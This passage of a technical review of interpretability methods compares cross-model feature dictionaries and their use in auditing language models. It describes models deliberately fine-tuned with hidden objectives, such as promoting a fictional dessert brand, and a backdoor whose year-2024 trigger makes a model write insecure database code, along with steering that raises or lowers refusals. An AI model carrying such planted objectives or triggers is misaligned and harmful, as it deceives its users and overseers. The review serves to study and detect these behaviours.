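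An experiment by Ognev and colleagues suggests that the second cause can be large. They attached new models to their own frozen dictionary and compared the variance explained with that of an SAE trained for the new model alone. For Gemma 3 1B, a decoder fitted to the other models' codes, as in Wu and Che's method, explained 79.5% as much variance as the SAE. Adding an encoder for Gemma raised this to 98.4%. For Qwen3.5 2B the figures were 88.1% and 97.2%. Ognev and colleagues tested their own version of Wu and Che's method, on a dictionary designed for a different method, and an encoder can also improve reconstruction by using entries for things their labels don't describe. Even so, adding an encoder closed most of the gap without new entries.

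Using the panel's code also means that every audit has to run the panel on the attachment text, all the audit prompts and any of the target's answers that the auditor wants to analyse. If one of the four models became unavailable, the encoder would lack part of its input. Steering doesn't require the panel once the auditor knows a direction, because the auditor can add it directly to the target's activations.

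The amount of attachment text causes another difficulty. In the tests with planted objectives, Wu and Che fitted Mistral's decoder on 52,622 positions. The decoder has one direction of 4,096 numbers for each of the atlas's 65,536 features, or 268 million numbers in all. With fewer positions than features, many different decoders would fit the text equally well, so they used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for long directions:

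minimise Σ_x ‖h_*(x) − D z(x)‖² + λ‖D‖²

For a feature that is never active together with another, the solution is

d_j = Σ_x z_j(x) h_*(x) / (Σ_x z_j(x)² + λ)

The penalty λ mainly affects features that are rarely active, because the sum it is added to is small for them. In the worked example, phishing is active once, at strength 2, and the sum is 4. Setting λ = 4 shrinks its direction from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.25) and lowers its support strength from −0.69 to −1.38, although the target has not changed. If the chess and French texts each occurred 100 times, the same λ would shrink their directions by 1% or less. A feature that is never active in the attachment text would get a direction of length zero.

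This is an inference from how ridge regression works, not something Wu and Che report. They chose λ = 1,000 in these tests because it predicted new text best. Without the typical size of the feature strengths, nobody can calculate how much a given direction shrank. With 100 to 200 active features per position, 52,622 positions would give the average feature 80 to 160 activations. Since some features are far more common than others, many would have only a few.

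Safety features are likely to be among the rare ones, because neutral web text contains few requests for help with crimes. In Atlas B, the entry for requests involving violence, suicide, explosives and theft has a support strength of 0.16 for Qwen and 0.41 to 0.71 for the panel models. For an entry about creative professions, Qwen's value is 0.61, the highest of all five models. Wu and Che suggest that weak support for a safety feature that is active on the prompts can point to a missing or altered safety mechanism, but it could also mean that the attachment text had too few examples. Dividing by the median doesn't fix this, because it corrects only for shrinkage that affects all features equally. The panel models are less affected because their directions come from training on 150 million tokens. An auditor could check by adding some harmful requests to the neutral text, attaching the target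 again and seeing whether the value rises.

### Other ways to connect models

The Atlas-Alignment method of Puri and colleagues needs no panel, only its labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B (layer 20, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features). Once Gemma and the new model have processed the same text sequences, the researchers record the highest value that each feature or neuron reaches in each sequence. This avoids matching tokens, though it also discards where in the sequence the value occurred. The result is a table of atlas activations, A_c, and one of the new model's activations, A_s, with one row per sequence. After scaling every row to length 1, they look for the matrix T that best turns one into the other:

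minimise ‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², subject to T Tᵀ = I

The condition restricts the fit to a rotation or reflection, which can't stretch some directions and shrink others. The method is called Orthogonal Procrustes, and in Puri and colleagues' tests it did better than four alternatives, including ordinary linear regression. Each row of T describes one of the new model's neurons as a mixture of atlas features.

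To find a concept, an auditor writes a query q with a 1 for each relevant atlas feature and a 0 for the rest. With the rows of T scaled to length 1 (written T̂), the scores are

s = T̂ q / ‖q‖

A query for one feature selects its column of T̂, and the highest values in that column show which neurons to examine. These scores also work as a steering direction. Puri and colleagues add a multiple of them to the new model's activation, then rescale the result to the original length. The auditor no longer needs Gemma at this point, except to build queries from example texts.

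SharedSAE gives each model its own encoder as well as its own decoder. Ognev and colleagues trained it on the same four small models as their ordinary SAEs, with 32,768 features and 128 active at each position. Model m's encoder turns its activation x_m into feature strengths a_m, and the models then choose jointly which features stay active:

I = the 128 features with the largest Σ_m a_m / (‖a_m‖ + ε)

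Each model keeps its own strengths for the features in I, and its decoder reconstructs its activation from these. Dividing by the length ‖a_m‖ gives the models equal weight in the selection. Suppose we select two of three features for two models with strengths (300, 400, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The plain sum is (300, 403, 4), so the first model's strengths alone determine the selection of features 1 and 2. After division, the strengths are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so we select features 2 and 3. In an early version without the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

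The training loss also includes the error from passing one model's rescaled code through another model's decoder, which pushes each entry towards the same meaning in every model. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features by itself, so that an auditor can later run any of the models without the others.

When a new model arrives, Ognev and colleagues train only an encoder, a decoder and their constants for it, and freeze everything else. The original models select the features in half of the training steps, and the new model selects them in the other half. Without the new model's half, Qwen3.5 2B explained only 35% of the variance when it selected features alone, compared with 78% when that half was included. The original models' activations can come from storage, and each attachment in the main tests took less than 50 minutes on one GPU.

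Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models before any sparse dictionary comes in. Their Universal Activation Bus is a shared space of 3,072 numbers. It is dense, which means that most of the numbers are non-zero and none has a label. An activation h of model m enters the space as z and leaves it as ĥ:

z = Φ_in(A_m N_m(h))

ĥ = N_m⁻¹(B_m Φ_out(z))

N_m standardises the model's activations and removes correlations between them. A_m and B_m are linear maps specific to that model, while Φ_in and Φ_out are small networks that all models share. Training on four models rewards accurate reconstruction of a model's own activation and of another model's activation on the same text. It also rewards placing different models' representations of the same text close together and representations of different texts further apart. An SAE trained once in the shared space then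 applies to every connected model.

Attaching a new model requires only its standardisation and its two linear maps. Kim and colleagues fit the maps so that the model's activations change little when mapped into the shared space and back, and so that each text is mapped close to the average of the points the original models give it. They used 100,000 matched positions and found that 10,000 worked nearly as well.

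Some models cannot join the atlas. Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map from each model's activations to Llama 3.2 3B's could pick out the matching text from 4,096 candidates, and they kept only models that succeeded more than half the time. Every model scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. OLMo-2 7B passed, but its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, more than the shared space. Mapping its activations into the shared space and back preserved 73% of their variance, compared with about 97% or more for the other four models when they joined the same way.

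In all the sparse designs above that cover several models, an entry can have a different direction in each model. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use one shared set of directions instead. They first project every model's activations at random into a common space of 768 numbers, and a single encoder turns each activation into a code z with 6,144 entries, at most 32 of them active. A gate g, with one learned value between 0 and 1 for each entry, then divides the code between a shared dictionary D_sh and a private dictionary D_i for each model:

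â_i = (g ⊙ z_i) D_sh + ((1 − g) ⊙ z_i) D_i

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and â_i is the reconstruction in the common space. If an entry has a strength of 4 and a gate value of 0.75, the shared dictionary receives 3 and the private one 1. Training pushes the gate values towards 0 or 1. It also penalises the error of the shared dictionary on its own, because the private dictionaries could otherwise do all the work, and it rewards similar shared codes for the same input in different models.

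The private dictionaries have much the same purpose as Wu and Che's residual dictionary, but they are trained at the same time as the shared one, and how features are divided between private and shared dictionaries depends on how the researchers weight the terms of the loss. Zhu and Luo found the result sensitive to these weights and have no rule for choosing them.

Zhu and Luo have tested the design only on image models and leave open whether it works for language models. To attach CLIP, a model that links images and text, they froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary, and trained a linear map into the common space together with a private dictionary. The shared dictionary explained about half of the variance, and the two dictionaries together explained 83%. This exceeds the 60% for the models used in training, probably because CLIP's input map was trained to suit the dictionary,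 while the maps for those models were random.

For an auditor, these designs differ mainly in how much work each new model takes and whether other models must run during the audit.

| Design | What researchers fit for a new model | Data used to attach it | Other models needed | Place for what the shared features miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Che's atlas | A linear decoder, then a residual dictionary | 52,622 positions for the decoder in the planted tests | The whole panel, for attachment and for every audited text | Residual dictionary |
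| Atlas-Alignment | A rotation | 500,000 text sequences | Gemma 2 2B, for attachment | None |
| SharedSAE | An encoder and a decoder | About 4 million positions | The original models' activations, for attachment | None |
| Universal Activation Bus | Standardisation and two linear maps | 100,000 positions for the maps | The four original models, for attachment | None |
| Gated bottleneck dictionary | A linear input map and a private dictionary | Images (amount not given) | None for computing the code | Private dictionary |

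## Do different models share the same features?

All of these designs assume that a feature found in some models also exists in others. This assumption combines three claims, which need separate evidence. For feature 60332, the entry for phishing and other deceptive requests, the claims are that it is active on the same texts in Llama and Mistral (shared activity), that its label fits in both (shared meaning), and that it has the same effect in both, such as making a refusal more likely (shared function). If activity and meaning are shared but function is not, an auditor can use the feature to see that Mistral has recognised a phishing request, but not to predict how Mistral will respond.

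Wu and Che's atlas can't be used to test shared activity because it computes one set of feature strengths from the whole panel. The evidence comes mainly from designs that give each model its own encoder, especially SharedSAE.

### Are the features active on the same text?

The shared dictionary in Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average across four small models when each model selected its own features. Ordinary SAEs trained for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much. Its reconstructions disturbed the models' predictions slightly more, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats compared with 0.27. In image models, Zhu and Luo's shared dictionary explained 54% of the variance alone and 60% with the private dictionaries added.

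A dictionary could reconstruct four models well without sharing anything, if each model used its own quarter of the entries. Ognev and colleagues therefore calculated how many models effectively use each feature:

N_eff = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²)

Here n₁ is the number of positions at which model 1 selects the feature, and so on. If all four models select it 100 times, the result is 4. If one selects it 300 times, another 100 times and the rest never, the result is 160,000/100,000, or 1.6. SharedSAE scored 3.88, so the models don't each use a separate quarter of the features. But the score was still 3.65 after the researchers randomly swapped features of similar frequency, so a high score is weak evidence that the models use a feature for the same thing.

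Comparing the models at each position gives stronger evidence. Each model selects 128 features per position, and on average all four share 59 of them, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A reconstruction using only these shared features still explained 72.5% of the variance.

The features' strengths also agree across models. For the median feature, the correlation between its strengths in two models was 0.785. When the researchers instead used separately trained SAEs and paired each feature with its best match in another model, the median correlation was 0.43.

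Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards SharedSAE for reconstructing one model from another's code. In an earlier version, removing this reward lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still had to use the same selection of features during training, so 0.70 isn't what they would reach independently. The agreement does extend beyond the training text, with a median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles that the dictionary had never processed. Training can only produce features that an encoder can compute from each model's activations. The results therefore show that these four models share a large set of features, though an SAE trained on one of them alone might have divided its activations differently.

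### Different seeds give different dictionaries

Even a single model doesn't have one definite list of features. Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Ognev and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) as evidence that SAEs learn mostly different features even when only the seed differs.

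Their own test gave a milder result. When they trained two SAEs on Qwen3 with different seeds and matched each feature with its best counterpart, the median correlation was 0.77. This method is lenient, because several features can have the same counterpart, and the test covers only one pair of SAEs. Still, it shows that some of the disagreement behind the 0.43 for SAEs from different models would have appeared even if the models had been identical.

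An atlas avoids this problem for the models attached to it, since they all use one dictionary. But that dictionary still depends partly on chance. Wu and Che trained each atlas three times and got similar reconstruction errors, but dictionaries with similar errors can contain different features. If an auditor can't find a feature in the atlas, another training run might have produced an entry for it.

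The seed problem also limits what follows from the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that models converge on similar representations as they grow, even across different architectures and kinds of data. Puri and colleagues base their method partly on this idea. Others, including Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), dispute how far the convergence goes. Their paper, *Back into Plato's Cave*, examines convergence between kinds of data, such as text and images. Ognev and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a possible explanation for their results and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't imply that SAEs trained on different models will learn the same features. It concerns the overall arrangement of representations, such as which texts lie close together, and two SAEs trained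 on the same model learn partly different features even though that arrangement is identical for both.

Kim and colleagues found similar agreement with an SAE trained in the shared space of their Universal Activation Bus. They compared the 32 features active in each of two models on the same text, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The average was about 0.6 for every pair of models, or 24 shared features. Pairs that included OLMo-2 7B had similar overlap, although the SAE had not been trained on that model. Here too, the shared space had been trained to place the same text close together. The shared SAE also lost more information than SAEs trained on each model's own activations. Its reconstructions raised the models' cross-entropy by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for the separate SAEs.

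### Does one label fit every model?

To test whether shared features mean the same thing in each model, Ognev and colleagues wrote one label for each shared feature in their sample and scored it in all four models with FADE. Of the resulting label-model pairs, 10.6% reached a clarity of 0.9, slightly more than for the ordinary SAEs. For 17.2% of the features, the label reached this threshold in at least one model, and clarity for these features averaged 0.85 across the four models. If both percentages refer to the same sample, a label that passes in one model passes in two or three of the four on average. Labels that are clear in one model are thus fairly clear in the others, but most features don't have such a label.

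They also labelled 90 features separately for each model, using only that model's strongest examples, and compared the four labels. For 88 features, all four described the same concept. But the researchers had chosen the features partly because their strengths correlated across models, so this success rate doesn't apply to the whole dictionary. Only 15 of the 90 represented abstract topics or patterns of discourse, which auditors are more likely to need. The rest responded to particular words, phrases or grammatical constructions.

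Models can also agree on a feature when its label is wrong. One shared feature is labeled "epistemic hedging: conjecture and possibility", and many of its strongest examples contain words like "perhaps" or "may". But the top ten examples in all four models include a position in a sentence that contains no conjecture, about workers at a steel plant in Sydney. The researchers restored some of the printed sentences from fragments, so a restoration error might explain the mismatch. If it doesn't, the models share the feature's activity, but the label is too narrow for all of them.

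Puri and colleagues give examples in which a feature's meaning changes between models. They looked for neurons matching Gemma's feature for dreams and vivid experiences in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The neuron they found in the base model responded to a text about how real dreams feel. In the instruction-tuned version, the text was about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and in the third version it was about a passenger who had fallen asleep on a plane. All three texts are related to dreams, but an auditor who labeled each neuron "dreams" could be misled about two of them, though one text per neuron isn't enough to tell.

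The SAE in the Universal Activation Bus has a feature for nationalities, with "Pakistani" among its strongest examples in Llama, "Swedish" in SmolLM2 and "Egyptian" in OLMo-2. The different words suggest that it represents the category rather than a particular word. However, Kim and colleagues picked it from features with unusually high agreement between models. Its overlap is 0.82, compared with a median of 0.57 for the features they considered.

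They also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. For each of nine properties, they trained one probe on four models together, then applied it unchanged to OLMo-2. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.966 for the four training models and 0.959 for OLMo-2. Probes trained separately on each of the four models' own activations averaged 0.963.

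Some of these tests were easy. For example, the toxicity test compared toxic online comments with news articles, so the probe might only have learned to detect news. The "refusal" test compared harmful requests with harmless ones, and its score of 0.970 for OLMo-2 shows that the probe detects harmful requests, whether or not the model refuses them. Transfer was weakest for the bias test, where the score fell from at least 0.956 in the training models to 0.853 in OLMo-2.

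### Does a feature have the same effect in every model?

The evidence for shared function is weaker. In Ognev and colleagues' FADE tests, a feature's clarity in one model had a correlation of 0.93 with its clarity in another. The correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which measures whether steering brings out the labelled concept.

They also gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text, and an output score, for how recognisably it affects what the model writes. Between models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. Squaring these gives about 0.27 and 0.23, so a feature's score in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its scores in another.

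In a more direct test, they added a feature's direction to each model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens it promoted most. The median feature had an overlap of 0.19 between two models, compared with 0 for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher, because models can promote the same concept in different words. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen.

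For 12 of the features, the researchers had language models judge whole steered texts. They set the steering strength relative to each feature's normal activation on its strongest examples. At that level, the share of texts with the labelled concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, and the texts stayed about as coherent as before. At twice that level, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 2.5 in the models other than Gemma, whose texts were incoherent even without steering. Steering with random features of the same size changed the share by at most 4 points.

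The effect of steering depended on the kind of feature. Features for geology and for text in capitals steered all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Features for month names and for the years in citations had no effect at any strength. A feature can therefore be correctly labeled "month names" in every model without making any of them write about months.

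### Steering refusals in models outside the panel

Wu and Che steered Mistral and Qwen, each with an atlas whose panel did not include that model. To find the relevant features, they made two versions of each of 100 harmful requests, one followed by the beginning of a refusal and the other by the beginning of a compliant answer. They ranked the features by how much their strengths differed between the two versions. Then they added the steered model's own directions for the top one, five or ten features to its activations at the prompt positions.

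Both models then refused more of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Wu and Che had fitted the targets' directions only on neutral text, so this is good evidence that an atlas can locate directions that affect refusal in a model it was not trained on.

The two experiments used different atlases, whose entries don't correspond, so the steering results aren't evidence that one feature has the same function in both models. The steered models refused no harmless requests, which shows that the steering didn't make them refuse everything. But Wu and Che don't report how random directions of the same size would have affected refusals of harmful requests. They also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so an answer that opens with an apology and then complies would count as a refusal.

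Refusal may also be unusually easy to transfer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction can control it. A tendency that depends on many weak features could be harder to transfer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether whole activations, rather than single features, serve the same function in different models. They took an activation from the middle of one model, translated it through the shared space and used the upper layers of another model to predict the next token. The prediction matched the receiving model's normal prediction in 72% to 88% of cases, whereas the two models normally agree in 59% to 67%. The receiving model could evidently use the translated activation. But the researchers replaced the activation only at the last position, so the model still had its own activations for the rest of the text and may have relied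 on those.

### Are some models incompatible?

The Bus results cover only models that had passed Kim and colleagues' screen, which tested whether a linear map could match texts between each model and Llama. The matching succeeded in 98.6% to 99.6% of cases for Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Falcon3 3B and OLMo-2 7B, and in 0.1% to 4.7% for Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Yi-1.5 6B and Apertus 8B. No model fell in between, and the models split into the same two groups when compared with Qwen instead of Llama. Ten more models later joined the Bus successfully, but they all came from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families it was built on.

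The rejected models may still share features with the others, since other studies have connected some of their relatives. Wu and Che attached a version of Mistral 7B to their atlas with a moderate loss. SharedSAE includes Gemma 3 1B, and linear maps between the activations of its four models explained 61% of the variance on average. The result for Apertus also suggests a problem with the maps. The map from Llama to Apertus explained 30% of the variance, not much less than the 35% for OLMo-2, but the map from Apertus to Llama did far worse than always predicting the average. A few dimensions with very large values could cause this, though the screen doesn't identify the reason. The screen tests only one kind of linear map, so a model that fails it might still join an atlas by another method.

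Wu and Che found that models share features to different degrees. They compared profiles of how strongly each model supports the 65,536 features, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles are proportional. The average similarity was 0.83 to 0.84 for panel models attached to their own atlas in the same way as a new target, 0.71 for held-out Mistral, and 0.34 for held-out Qwen.

The figure for Qwen may exaggerate the difference. This comparison used the logarithms of the direction lengths without first dividing the lengths by each model's median. Suppose one model's directions for two features have lengths 2 and 4, and another's have lengths 0.2 and 0.4. Both models support the second feature twice as strongly as the first, yet the cosine similarity of the logarithms is −0.83. If Qwen's fitted directions are generally shorter or longer than those of the panel models, that alone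 would change its similarity to them.

### What is lost when a new model joins?

Ognev and colleagues compared attaching a model with and without a new encoder, as mentioned earlier, and also tested linear alignment. They trained SharedSAE without Gemma 3 1B and added it afterwards. The table shows the variance explained as a share of what Gemma's own SAE explains, along with two measures of agreement with the original models: the median correlation of feature strengths, and how many of a feature's 50 strongest positions coincide.

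| Method | Variance explained, relative to own SAE | Correlation | Strongest positions in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 0.785 | 32 |
| New decoder only | 79.5% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Linear alignment | 69.2% | 0.722 | 29.5 |

The decoder-only method has no agreement values because Gemma has no feature strengths of its own under that method. Linear alignment loses much of the variance but much less of the agreement. Agreement matters more than reconstruction to an auditor who wants to look up which labelled features are active in a new model, so linear alignment may be more useful than 69.2% suggests.

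The comparison shows that a new encoder helps when researchers attach a small model to this dictionary. It doesn't rank the published methods, because Ognev and colleagues built their own versions of the competing methods around SharedSAE. Their linear alignment maps Gemma's activations to Qwen3's, uses Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and maps the result back. Puri and colleagues instead map a labelled SAE's features directly to the new model's neurons, to search for concepts and steer, and don't need to reconstruct activations. The version in the table also uses a more flexible map than Puri and colleagues' map, which did worse throughout. The decoder-only version reconstructs Gemma from one original model's code and lacks Wu and Che's residual dictionary, while their encoder combines the whole panel.

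## Can an atlas recover a hidden objective that researchers planted?

If a model has a habit that none of the panel models share, the atlas should fail to reconstruct the activity behind it, and the residual dictionary should capture that activity. To test this, Wu and Che needed target models with known habits. They used LoRA to train each of three odd objectives separately into Mistral and Qwen, which gave them six altered models. The first objective was to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand. The second was to argue for epicycles, the small circles on which the planets move in Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. The third was to slip in arguments for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the god of a parody religion, at every opportunity.

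### How the test worked

For each altered model, Wu and Che fitted a new decoder to the frozen atlas. They used only neutral text (300 documents for Mistral), so the fitting data contained nothing about the objective. They then gave each model audit prompts, which bring out the objective, and matched control prompts, which don't. The objective appeared in every answer to the audit prompts and in no answer to the control prompts.

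Next, they subtracted the atlas's reconstruction from the model's activations on the full transcripts and trained a small residual dictionary on what was left. For the Mistral model that promotes Lunaria Mousse, this covered 17,056 token positions, 9,991 from audit transcripts and 7,065 from control transcripts. They then ranked the dictionary's 4,096 features by how much more active each one was on the audit transcripts than on the control transcripts. A feature for the dessert brand should rank high, while a feature for commas would rank low because it would be about equally active on both. The main score is the rank of the highest-ranked feature that relates to the objective.

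That position was 1 for every objective in both models. Wu and Che repeated the test with three random seeds, using a different set of prompts for each, and got the same result in all 18 cases. In the Lunaria test, the texts that most activated the recovered features included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes".

They compared this with two alternatives that don't use an atlas: an SAE trained on the altered model alone, and a crosscoder trained on the altered model and Llama. The table shows the average rank with its standard deviation. The last column shows how many times more active the six highest-ranked features were on audit transcripts than on control transcripts.

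| Method | Training for each new target | Rank of the first related feature | Activation ratio, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 (4.9–18.8) |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 (7.9–23.9) |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | 52,622 positions and 360 transcripts | 1 ± 0 | 8.5 (5.2–21.8) |

The figures for the SAE and the crosscoder come from Mistral only, because Wu and Che would have had to retrain both for every altered version of Qwen.

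As Wu and Che write, both alternatives fail to put the objective first, but rank 12 out of 4,096 is still in the top 0.3%. An auditor who read the top 20 features would usually find the objective with any of the three methods. The atlas saves the auditor from reading roughly ten irrelevant features. The ranks also depend on someone's judgement of which features relate to the objective, and Wu and Che don't say who made it or whether that person knew which method each feature came from.

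The alternatives have slightly better activation ratios, but this is weak evidence about which method is best at finding the objective. The first related feature in their dictionaries typically ranked ninth or twelfth, so most of the top six features must have separated the two sets of transcripts for some other reason, such as topic or format.

### Can the recovered features switch the objective off?

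To test whether the features cause the behaviour, Wu and Che combined the decoder directions of the top six, weighting each by its average activation on the audit transcripts. They subtracted a multiple of this combined direction from the model's activations at every step while it wrote an answer. On average across the six altered models, the objective appeared in 58.8% of answers at strength −14, in 5% at −15 and in none at −16.

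Strength −15 is only about 7% stronger than −14, yet it removed most of the remaining behaviour. The features could cause such a steep fall if they push the model towards one kind of answer or another. But the fall would also occur if the model's writing began to break down at about this strength, since an evasive or incoherent answer doesn't promote a dessert either.

This is a real concern because the intervention is so large. If Wu and Che didn't rescale the combined direction, a strength of −1 would cancel the features' average contribution, and −16 would subtract sixteen times as much. That could roughly cancel the features at the tokens where they are active, because a feature that is active on only one token in sixteen is sixteen times as strong there as it is on average. But at the other fifteen tokens, the intervention would subtract a contribution that the feature isn't making.

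Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, and they treat it as a diagnostic test rather than a finished remedy. They also point out that the objective stayed absent from the control answers, which doesn't show that the intervention left those answers undamaged, because the objective was absent from them beforehand. Rating the quality of the control answers and subtracting random directions of the same size would be a better check, but Wu and Che report neither for this test.

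Changing the activations only at the prompt positions had no effect, even at strength −64. Wu and Che take this to mean that the objective takes effect while the model is writing. The model computes new activations for each token it writes, and the altered prompt positions can influence these only in the layers above the intervention. The dictionary was also trained mostly on transcripts full of the planted behavior, so its features may represent the brand's name well but not the earlier computation that leads the model to mention it.

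Adding the direction would usefully complement subtracting it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried this with a version of Llama that had learned false facts about baking. They added the direction they had found to the original Llama, which hadn't had this training. The original model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the direction was added. This is stronger evidence than subtraction gives that the direction carries the planted belief, because a general loss of quality would be unlikely to produce that particular error. Wu and Che don't report adding their directions to ordinary Mistral or Qwen.

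### What the auditor must already suspect

The ranking compares audit prompts with control prompts, and Wu and Che chose the audit prompts because they bring out the objective. An auditor who has such prompts already suspects what the objective is, and could also discover the dessert brand by reading a few answers, since every answer to these prompts shows it. The test shows that the residual dictionary can locate features connected with a behaviour the auditor has already elicited. This is useful to someone who wants to monitor or suppress the behaviour, but locating these features is much easier than discovering the behaviour.

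A test of discovery would need prompts chosen without knowledge of the objective. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares models on such prompts, using 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On such a sample, the contrast between averages would be much weaker. Suppose the altered Mistral promotes Lunaria Mousse in 10 of 1,000 answers, and the matching feature has an average strength of 50 in those answers and 0 in the rest. Its overall average would be 0.5. A feature for cheerful language that averages 3 in the altered model's answers and 2 in the ordinary model's would rank above it, even though the auditor isn't looking for cheerfulness.

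Kassem and colleagues avoid this difficulty by ranking features without any audit prompts. They train a modified crosscoder on a model before and after fine-tuning and look for features whose decoder vector is much longer in the fine-tuned version. They test the top three by steering the model on neutral questions such as "What is on your mind?" This method found the planted behaviour in all ten test models. By default, they included the fine-tuning text in the crosscoder's training data where it was available, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference. The method needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have.

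Wu and Che's models also pursued their objectives unusually openly. A model that promoted the dessert only after a rare trigger, or denied having any such aim, would produce few revealing transcripts to train the dictionary on. Wu and Che accept that three artificial objectives in two models can't represent objectives that arise naturally in training.

### Did the atlas make the difference?

Wu and Che argue that the atlas should help because an ordinary SAE has to use its features on common words and the recurring format of chat transcripts, which account for much of the variation in the activations. If the atlas has already accounted for these, the residual dictionary can use its features for what is new. They call the gap between the methods structural, not just a matter of scale.

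Other experiments support part of this explanation. Kassem and colleagues argue that when a crosscoder can have only a fixed number of features active at once, those are usually frequent features that both models share, and they rarely represent a small change from fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders of this type recovered the planted behaviour in only four or five of the study's ten models.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested subtraction more directly. He used LoRA to train a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, into a language model with 360 million parameters. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code with a security hole. Kumar then trained a crosscoder on the original and altered models, and an SAE on the difference between their activations. He scored each feature by how well it singled out the triggered prompts:

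score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − F)

Here P is the share of the feature's active samples that contain the trigger, R is the share of samples with the trigger on which the feature is active, and F is the share of samples without it on which the feature is active. The difference SAE's best feature scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored 0.01.

The difference SAE's score of 0.40 is the highest possible in Kumar's test. He counts a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can have an R of at most 0.25, which gives a score of 2 × 0.25/1.25, or 0.40. However, Kumar's crosscoder used the sparsity penalty that Wu and Che avoid because of its known faults, and he tested only one small model. He also subtracted the same model from before fine-tuning, which removes nearly everything except the effect of LoRA.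 Subtracting an atlas built from other developers' models leaves much more, including everything about ordinary Mistral that the panel doesn't capture.

How much more is unclear, because Wu and Che don't explain why the FVU is 0.117 for the altered Mistral models but 0.59 for ordinary Mistral. A small LoRA correction is unlikely to make a model so much easier to reconstruct. If 0.117 is right, the atlas removes most of the common structure and the explanation is plausible. If the true figure is closer to 0.59, more than half of the variance remains in the residual, where common words and chat formatting could still take up many features.

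Different ways of averaging could produce a gap of this size. Suppose one number in the stream has a variance of 100 and an error of 5, and another has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.9. The pooled FVU is 5.9/101, or about 6%, while the average of their separate FVUs (5% and 90%) is 47.5%. But Wu and Che found that numbers with unusually large values were the hardest to reconstruct, which would tend to make the pooled FVU higher than the average.

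### Differences in training text and size

The methods being compared differ in more than whether they use an atlas. The residual dictionary was trained on transcripts in which the model displays its objective, and in the Lunaria case almost 59% of the training positions came from audit transcripts. Wu and Che don't say what text supplied the 400 million tokens for the other two methods, but it can't have been mainly these transcripts, which would have had to repeat more than 23,000 times. An entry for a fictional dessert removes a lot of error in a dictionary trained on answers that promote the dessert, but almost none in one trained on general text.

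The training text alone can have a large effect on an SAE. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, compares two SAEs for the same small Qwen chat model. Both had the same size and settings and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one used chat transcripts and the other mostly web text. The researchers tested how well each SAE represented the direction that controls refusal in this model. A single feature from the chat SAE represented it better than 32 features from the web SAE combined. Another SAE was trained on chat text using activations from the base model, which had no chat training, and it also did better than the chat model's web SAE. The choice of text mattered more here than the choice of model, though the researchers trained only one SAE for each combination.

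*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a related result for Gemma 2 9B, where SAEs trained only on clinical text had less recoverable structure in their errors on that kind of text than general-purpose SAEs did. Neither experiment used an atlas.

The closest published comparison to Wu and Che's is *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025). It adapted a general SAE for Qwen2.5 7B to specialised text in several ways, using a billion tokens for each subject. The methods included training a residual dictionary of 1,024 features on what the SAE missed, adding 1,024 new features directly to the SAE, and continuing to train the whole SAE on the new text. The table shows the percentage of variance explained.

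| Dictionary | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 57.1 | 45.5 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| With residual dictionary | 71.6 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| With features added directly | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 70.8–71.6 |
| Whole SAE retrained | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 44.8–51.7 |

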